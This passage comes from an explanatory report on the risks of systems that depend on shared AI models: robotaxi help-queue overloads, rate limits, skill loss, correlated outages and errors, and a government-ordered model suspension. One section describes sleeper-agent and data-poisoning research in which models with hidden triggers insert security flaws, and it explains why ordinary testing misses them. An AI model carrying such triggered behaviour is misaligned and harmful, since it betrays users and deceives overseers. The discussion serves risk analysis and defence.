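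Waymo staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they send fewer questions. An internal alert also goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. At a city hearing in March, Waymo said it had also created a triage system for operational problems and improved its staffing for major incidents. It wouldn't tell the city how many more staff it had hired or how long its stopped cars had blocked traffic, so outsiders can't judge whether it could handle another surge. In July, after Waymo cars were involved in gridlock during Independence Day celebrations, the mayor asked California for standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

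### How a queue gets out of hand

Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars ask for help or how long its staff take to answer each request. Simple arithmetic with assumed rates can still show how quickly such a system can go from working well to failing. In February 2026, Waymo reported having 70 remote staff and 3,000 cars. If each request takes one person 20 seconds, each person can handle 3 requests a minute, and all 70 together can handle 210.

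| Each car asks every | Requests a minute | Change in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 150 | None, because the staff have time to spare |
| 14.3 minutes | 210 | At the limit |
| 10 minutes | 300 | Grows by 90 a minute |

When the cars ask every 10 minutes, 900 requests are waiting after 10 minutes. The staff answer 210 a minute, so a new request waits 900 ÷ 210 = 4.3 minutes. When the cars go back to asking every 20 minutes, the backlog shrinks by only 60 requests a minute, so clearing it takes another 15 minutes.

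The calculation assumes that requests keep arriving at 300 a minute. If cars send no further requests while they wait, the queue grows more slowly and levels off at about 900 stationary cars, or 30% of the fleet, with a wait of about 4 minutes. If each car sent a request after every 5 minutes of driving, 65% of the fleet would be stationary at any moment.

Harder questions can also overload the staff. If each reply takes 30 seconds instead of 20, they can handle only 140 requests a minute, fewer than the ordinary 150. A larger fleet could overload them too. Waymo's fleet had reached 4,488 cars by November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). At one question per car every 20 minutes, that fleet would send 224 requests a minute, too many for 70 people.

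A local problem can also delay cars elsewhere if they share the same staff. Suppose 829 of the 3,000 cars are in a blackout and the rest each send a request every 20 minutes as usual. If each car in the blackout sends requests more than about once every 8 minutes, the whole system is overloaded and cars in other cities wait too.

*Saturation* (2025), a software engineer's post about the San Francisco case on the blog Surfing Complexity, notes that a company can rent more computers at short notice but not more trained people. The provider of a hosted model can, in principle, add computers, but it still limits how much each customer can use.

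### Rate limits and retries

A rate limit caps the calls or tokens a customer may use in a given time, usually a minute. Suppose the forty delivery robots share a limit of 60,000 input tokens a minute. If each question uses 3,000 tokens, they can make 20 calls a minute. They normally make 3 or 4, so the builder might never notice the limit. If a lift fails and every robot asks once a minute, they need 40 calls. Shortening the prompt to 1,500 tokens would allow all 40, which is another reason to keep prompts short.

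Careless retries make an overload worse. Suppose the provider enforces the limit as one call every three seconds, and all forty robots call at the same moment. One gets through and 39 receive an error. If every rejected robot tries again three seconds later, one more gets through each time. The last robot gets its answer after about two minutes, by which time the robots have made 820 calls, 780 of which were rejected. If the provider counts rejected calls towards the limit, most of the robots may never get through.

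The usual remedy is exponential backoff with jitter, in which a program waits longer after each failure and picks the exact delay at random:

delay = random time between 0 and the smaller of (longest allowed wait) and (first wait × 2^failures)

With a first wait of 1 second and a maximum of 30, a robot waits a random time of up to 2 seconds after one failure, up to 4 after two, and up to 30 after five or more. The doubling reduces the load while the provider is having problems, and the randomness stops the robots from all calling at the same time again. If the 39 robots above spread their retries at random over two minutes, about 25 would get through on the first retry and 12 on the second. All 40 robots would need roughly 95 calls in total instead of 820, but the last few to get through would wait more than four minutes.

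Random delays are meant for programs that can't coordinate with one another. Forty robots in one building can coordinate, so a small program that collects their questions and releases one every three seconds works better. All forty questions then reach the model in two minutes with 40 calls. The robots must be able to bypass this program if it breaks, or it adds another way for them all to lose access to the model.

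A shared queue also lets urgent questions go first. If four of the forty robots are blocking a doorway, the last of them might wait two minutes when questions go out in order of arrival, but with priority all four questions go out within 12 seconds. Ordinary code should decide which questions are urgent, based on where the robot is standing, because priority has no effect if every question is marked urgent.

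The queue should also drop questions whose deadline has passed. In the car example, with a wait of 4.3 minutes, staff who answered strictly in order would reply too late to any car that needed an answer within two minutes. Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor sorting of requests can cause much longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking one another, so a reply to one car might have been useless until the car in front had moved.

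### Losing the ability to act alone

All of this assumes that the robot can act sensibly without advice, but a robot trained with an adviser may never have learned to.

Suppose the robot's network receives both the camera image and the model's recommendation, and earns a reward for choosing the right lift. Copying the recommendation works 95% of the time from the first day, while learning to choose from the image might take thousands of attempts. Training strengthens whatever leads to reward, so the network learns to copy and learns little about choosing a lift from the image. The robot performs well until the recommendation is missing, so nobody notices the problem before then.

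A robot can also become dependent when the adviser corrects its actions directly. Suppose it makes one mistake in every 100 steps and the adviser always puts it right. The robot never learns what to do after a mistake. If it then works alone, and in the worst case its first mistake takes it into unfamiliar situations where it keeps choosing wrongly, the average number of wrong steps in 100 is

(1 − 0.99) + (1 − 0.99²) + … + (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) = about 37

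Ross, Gordon and Bagnell demonstrated the problem in 2011 with a racing game, in which a program learned to steer by copying a person. When the program trained only on the person's laps, more laps didn't improve its driving, because they contained so few mistakes to recover from. In the researchers' method, DAgger, the person drove only at the start. After that the program drove, and the person supplied the right steering for each position it reached. After 15 rounds, the program had stopped falling off the track.

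Another way to prevent dependence is to fade the adviser out. In 2018, Schmitt and colleagues at DeepMind trained a program on 30 tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, with several expert programs as teachers. The student chose its own actions throughout, and its training minimised

loss on the task + λ × difference from the teacher's choices

A large λ makes the student imitate its teachers. As λ falls during training, the student depends more on its own results, and when λ reaches zero, the teachers no longer affect its training. The student took about a tenth of the steps to match a program trained from scratch, and its final score was 42% higher. So learning from an adviser can leave a system better at working alone, provided it has to do the work itself and the adviser's influence shrinks over time.

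If the network takes the advice as an input, its builder can get a similar effect by withholding the advice in a random share of training runs.

### Testing the system without its adviser

The test for dependence is to run the system without its adviser and compare its performance with that of a system that never had an adviser. A drop from the system's own advised performance isn't enough to show dependence, because losing a useful source of information would also lower performance.

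Bastani and colleagues ran this comparison with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey who practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one. In an exam without the chatbot, they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127%, but its users did only about as well in the exam as the students without a chatbot, so higher practice scores did not mean better exam scores with either version.

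For the delivery robot, the results in a simulator might look like this:

| System | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Trained with the model, model available | 94% |
| Trained with the model, model switched off | 71% |
| Trained without a model | 85% |

Switching the model off lowers the robot's success rate by 23 percentage points. Nine of those points are the advantage the model gave over a robot trained alone, and the other 14 are the loss caused by dependence on the model. The comparison is fair only if both robots get the same amount of training. About 135 test cases per robot are enough to detect the 14-point gap between 71% and 85%, according to the formula for comparing model versions.

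On average, the dependent robot is still the better choice unless the model is unavailable more than 9 ÷ 23 = 39% of the time, and hardly any provider would be that unreliable. During an outage, though, it does much worse. The forty robots make 200 of these decisions an hour. Without the model, a fleet of dependent robots would get 58 of them wrong, and a fleet of the others 30. If each rescue takes five minutes, the building would need five employees for the dependent robots or three for the others, all at short notice.

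The builder should test several ways of losing the model's advice, because a system can cope with one and fail at another. Separate runs should cover a model that is missing from the start, one that disappears partway through, one that returns errors and one that answers too late. A network that has never received a blank where the recommendation normally goes may respond strangely to it.

Employees can lose skills in the same way. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so something else may have caused part of the fall. Still, if the delivery robot's last fallback is an employee who hasn't guided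 one in a year, the builder shouldn't count on quick or correct help. Switching the model off for a quiet hour each month would give the staff some practice and also test the robots.

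## When many systems depend on the same model

A building can cope with a delivery robot that is stuck 1% of the time. Suppose a city has 10,000 of them, belonging to hundreds of companies. If they get stuck independently, about 100 are stuck at any moment and the number rarely passes 130, so a rescue service with 150 people can keep up. If a fault in a shared model makes them all get stuck together, none are stuck 99% of the time, but the service has 10,000 to free in the other 1%. A builder can't tell from testing a single robot whether the robots will fail independently or together, because each one is stuck 1% of the time in both cases.

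When many systems depend on the same model, they can all lose its advice at once or all receive the same wrong advice. Anyone who can alter or withdraw the model also has power over every system that relies on it.

### Losing advice together

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT had overlapping outages. Outages are common, but it is unusual for all three services to fail at once, as Walker noted that morning in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026). The explanations below come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), and the start times for Claude and Grok come from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. All times are in UTC.

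| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | What the company said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 13:23 | By 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:07 | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | About 14:43 | 15:17, with further errors until 16:55 | A routing error, for the first part |

For at least 34 minutes, all three were returning errors to some users. Some people also had trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google didn't confirm a fault.

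Nobody has established that the outages shared a cause. The big cloud companies reported no major failure at the time, and Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* concluded that the evidence pointed to "overlapping outages, not one common outage".

There is some reason to suspect that the Claude and Grok failures were linked. They began within seven minutes of each other, and Anthropic rents computing capacity in Memphis from SpaceX, whose AI business makes Grok. In May, the programmer Willison (2026) quoted a SpaceX prospectus that describes the contract. SpaceX's AI business also apologised to its "impacted compute partners" after the failures. But Anthropic hasn't said where its own fault was, and a failure in Memphis wouldn't explain ChatGPT's routing error more than an hour later.

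Outages can also spread between providers that share no equipment. Suppose three providers have equal capacity, each runs at 75% of it, and one fails. If its customers' software switches evenly to the other two, demand on each rises to 112.5% of capacity. There is no public evidence that an outage spread this way on 3 September, but the risk grows as more builders set up automatic switching.

### What a second provider is worth

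If a provider is down 0.5% of the time, a robot that uses only that provider goes without advice for 43.8 hours a year. With two providers, the robot has no adviser only when both are down:

share of time with no adviser = share lost to shared causes + (first provider's separate downtime × second provider's separate downtime)

If the two providers fail independently, both are down for 0.005 × 0.005 of the time, or 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of each provider's downtime has a cause that affects both, they are down together for 0.0005 of the time, or 4.4 hours a year, and separate failures that happen to overlap add about 11 minutes.

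| Arrangement | Time with no adviser in a year |
|---|---|
| One provider | 43.8 hours |
| Two providers, nothing shared | 13 minutes |
| Two providers, a tenth of downtime shared | 4.6 hours |
| Three providers, the same tenth shared by all | 4.4 hours |

A second provider still removes about 90% of the downtime, so it is well worth having, but adding a third removes almost none of the downtime that remains.

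The 0.5% is realistic. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives the companies' own uptime figures for 90 days, 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website. The 13 minutes a year is much less realistic, because the overlap on the morning of 3 September alone lasted more than two and a half times that long. One morning can't show how often failures coincide, and many requests may still have got through, but a builder shouldn't assume that failures are independent.

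The builder can control some shared causes of failure. Both providers may sit behind the same gateway service or in the same cloud region, and the robot reaches both over the building's internet connection. If that connection is down 0.1% of the time, the robot loses both models for 8.8 hours a year, nearly twice the downtime from everything else in the two-provider sum. The second model also needs its own tests and thresholds, like any replacement. It needs to receive a small share of the everyday questions too, so that the builder finds out before an emergency if it has stopped working.

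### Why everyone choosing the best model can be worse

A shared mistake may be harder to notice than an outage, because every system that might have detected it has the same wrong answer.

Kleinberg and Raghavan made this argument in 2021, calling the problem algorithmic monoculture by comparison with farms that all plant one crop. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their argument that a shared scoring rule can be the best choice for each organisation separately, but its correlated errors can leave them collectively worse off than noisier, independent judgments would.

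A small invented example shows how this can happen. Two firms each hire one person from the same large pool, in random order, and one candidate is outstanding. A screening program ranks that candidate first 60% of the time and second 18% of the time. A firm's own staff rank the candidate first only 55% of the time, but the two firms' staff make different mistakes. If both firms use the program and it is wrong, the second firm gets the outstanding candidate only if the program ranked that person second. If both use their staff, the second firm has a fresh 55% chance whenever the first firm misses. These are a firm's chances of hiring the outstanding candidate, averaged over picking first and second:

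| | Other firm uses the program | Other firm uses its staff |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the program | 39.0% | 43.5% |
| Firm uses its staff | 38.5% | 39.9% |

Each firm does better with the program whatever the other does, so both use it and get 39.0%. If both had kept their less accurate staff, each would have got 39.9%.

The loss is small and occurs only if the program is just slightly better than the staff. If the program ranked the right person first 80% of the time, both firms would gain by sharing it. Peng and Garg argued in 2024 that monoculture can help applicants on average, because those with several offers can choose between them.

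The hiring model doesn't transfer directly to delivery robots, because one robot's correct reading of a sign takes nothing away from another's. But the robots do compete for lifts and for the people who rescue them, and advice to take lift B is worse when forty robots receive it at once. Each company has good reason to buy the most accurate model it can afford, but the city, rather than the companies, bears the extra risk when they all buy the same one.

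### How often different models make the same mistake

Using different companies' models would solve this if the models made different mistakes. Mostly they don't.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, covering more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. A builder who picks the two best models available is therefore likely to get two that make many of the same mistakes.

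Later work mostly agrees. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims, and the second model exposed only between a third and two fifths of the better one's mistakes. Choosing the second model from a different family made almost no difference. The delivery robot's model is wrong on 35 of every 100 questions about unusual situations. If the same range applied there, a second model would catch at most 14 of those 35 mistakes.

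Some pairs of models do fail separately, at least on some tasks. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no relation between the errors of Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, with a correlation of 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match. Another group of models in the same tests had a correlation of 0.90, so a builder has to measure the pair they plan to use.

A high correlation between models' errors doesn't necessarily mean that the models share a flaw. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. But if three excellent forecasters all give an event a 10% chance and it happens, they all have the same large error even though none of them made a mistake.

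*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that models can seem to share errors simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of questions. But if each is right on 95% of the easy half and 65% of the hard half, both are wrong on about 6%, even if their errors are independent within each half. When Jo and colleagues allowed for question difficulty in the same kind of data that Kim and colleagues had used, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative.

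That doesn't settle the matter, because researchers estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in the sample shares a blind spot, the questions in it look hard. Jo and colleagues showed this by first comparing only OpenAI's models, which seemed unrelated to one another until the researchers added other companies' models. They couldn't tell which explanation was right.

When both models misread a sign for a robot, the builder needs to know why in order to choose a remedy. A person may read the sign easily if the models share a weakness. But if the sign is just hard to read, a person may fail too, and the better remedy is to replace the sign. To find out which is the case, the builder can give both models and an employee the same test questions and count how often they choose the same wrong option.

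### Who can change the model or take it away

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most powerful models, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, and the company had to switch the models off for every customer to ensure compliance. Willison (2026) had a program that greeted Fable 5 about once a minute. It got a normal reply at 9:57 pm and an error at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic's policy of giving 60 days' notice before retiring a model did not protect customers from this shutdown.

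The government feared that hostile users could get round the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen revealed only minor, already known flaws that other companies' models could also find. A note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, called the order the first known US use of export controls of this kind. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that access was back worldwide by the next day.

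Anthropic's other models kept working throughout, and the error message in Willison's log recommended one of them, Opus 4.8. A robot that treated the error as an ordinary outage would have kept retrying for 18 days. One that switched models automatically would have run a model its builder might never have tested.

Even large customers find it hard to switch suppliers quickly. The US Department of War fell out with Anthropic in early 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that about three months later the department had moved at least two thirds of its AI work to other suppliers and promised that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider". A delivery company using the same model would have had no say in Anthropic's restrictions, or in a government's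 decision in June to stop Anthropic from supplying the model.

Companies further up the supply chain can also have control. According to the SpaceX prospectus, either side could end the Memphis contracts on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, found later terms in Anthropic's October filing that rule out any notice before January 2027. A builder who depends on Claude therefore depends to some extent on a competitor of Anthropic, under a contract the builder didn't sign.

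Altering a model is harder to notice than withdrawing it. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a hidden trigger. About the same number worked for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, though the larger models trained on far more text. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and it is uncertain how far the result extends to the largest models or to more harmful behaviour.

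The tests a builder can run are poorly suited to finding a hidden trigger. The robot's fixed test set, silent trial and reliability records all measure ordinary behaviour, and the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. If the trigger then appears in thousands of places at once, no single builder's records would have given any warning. The experiments used research models, so they show that the flaw is possible, but not that any model in public use has it.

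### What the cyber agencies advise

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025, advises companies that run power stations, dams and water works on using AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies, and the nine agencies come from seven countries.

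The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because they can produce plausible but false answers. They note that operators typically use language models in business systems, away from the equipment, and narrower predictive models nearer the machinery. They also want people involved wherever AI actively controls equipment, because a problem can grow before the operators notice it.

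The rest of the advice is close to what the delivery robot needs:

- **Drift.** A model can become less accurate because the plant has changed, even if the model hasn't. Operators should log its inputs and outputs, keep checking its accuracy, and set the level at which the plant goes back to systems without AI.
- **Operator skill.** Staff who rely on AI can forget how to run the plant by hand. They should keep practising and learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor.
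- **Failsafes.** Every process that uses AI needs a way back to ordinary automation or manual control. The plant's emergency procedures should cover how to bypass or replace the AI.

Version pinning does not prevent this kind of drift. If the building where the delivery robot works replaces its lifts, an unchanged model can start giving worse advice the same day.

The guidance is voluntary and meant for individual operators, so a water company could follow all of it without knowing that a nearby power company depends on the same model. The agencies tell operators to ask suppliers where their models run and whether a product can work without a constant connection. A regulator would need this information to find such shared dependencies.

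### From shared dependence to catastrophe

The argument that shared dependence could end in catastrophe, meaning mass deaths or a lasting collapse of essential services, needs five things to happen. The evidence for them is very uneven:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Critical systems come to depend on a few models | Documented for offices and software work, much weaker for the control of physical equipment |
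| One fault, order or attack affects them all together | Documented for loss of access, measured in tests for shared errors, experimental for planted flaws |
| The systems do harm as a result | Documented on a small scale, though not with language models |
| The harm grows faster than people can contain it | Conjecture |
| The damage is vast and lasting | Conjecture |

The best evidence for the third step comes from robotaxis, such as the Waymo cars that held up an ambulance and fire crews during the San Francisco power cut. The stopped cars also make the fourth step somewhat plausible, because they obstructed the emergency response. But the city recovered within about a day. To become catastrophic, the failure would also have to disable the means of recovery, for example because the repair crews, the hospitals and the power company all relied on the failed model, and nobody has documented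 such a case.

Multiplying together a probability for each step gives an estimate that depends almost entirely on guesses. Five steps at 50% each give 3%, and five at 10% give 1 in 100,000. The steps also aren't independent, because a heatwave or a storm makes several of them more likely at once. An accident happens at a random moment, but an attacker with control of a model could wait for such weather.

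Local controllers weaken the third step more than anything else does. A robot that can brake, keep to its route and park without advice does little harm when the model fails or gives dangerous advice. But if every local controller responds by stopping, the wrong advice causes a mass shutdown. The controllers can also share a fault. All forty delivery robots run the same braking software, so a fault in it would remove the protection from all of them.

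Physical limits restrict what each machine can do, whatever its software does. A light robot limited to 1.5 metres per second can't do much damage, and a mechanical relief valve opens at its set pressure even if every computer in the plant is wrong. But limits on each machine don't limit their combined effect. If 500,000 electric heaters of 2 kilowatts take advice from the same model and all switch on in the same minute, they add 1,000 megawatts of demand, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, even though each heater is within its limits. A random delay in each heater, like the one that spreads out retries, would prevent the surge even if the advice were malicious.

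Using several suppliers means fewer systems fail at once. If the city's 10,000 robots were split evenly between four models, a fault in one model would strand 2,500 robots, though such faults would happen about four times as often. This is usually worthwhile because the other 7,500 robots would keep working. The benefit is smaller when suppliers have the same faults at the same time. Based on the measurements, they seem to share fewer outages than wrong answers.

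All three protections work best against sudden failures and would do much less against advice that is slightly wrong everywhere for a long time. Suppose a model recommends replacing worn pumps a few months too late at thousands of waterworks. No brake or valve would respond, each plant's records would look normal for years, and a second model might make the same recommendation. This is also conjecture, but it is the risk that the usual safeguards address least. Engineers can guard against it by continuing to inspect some of the pumps themselves.
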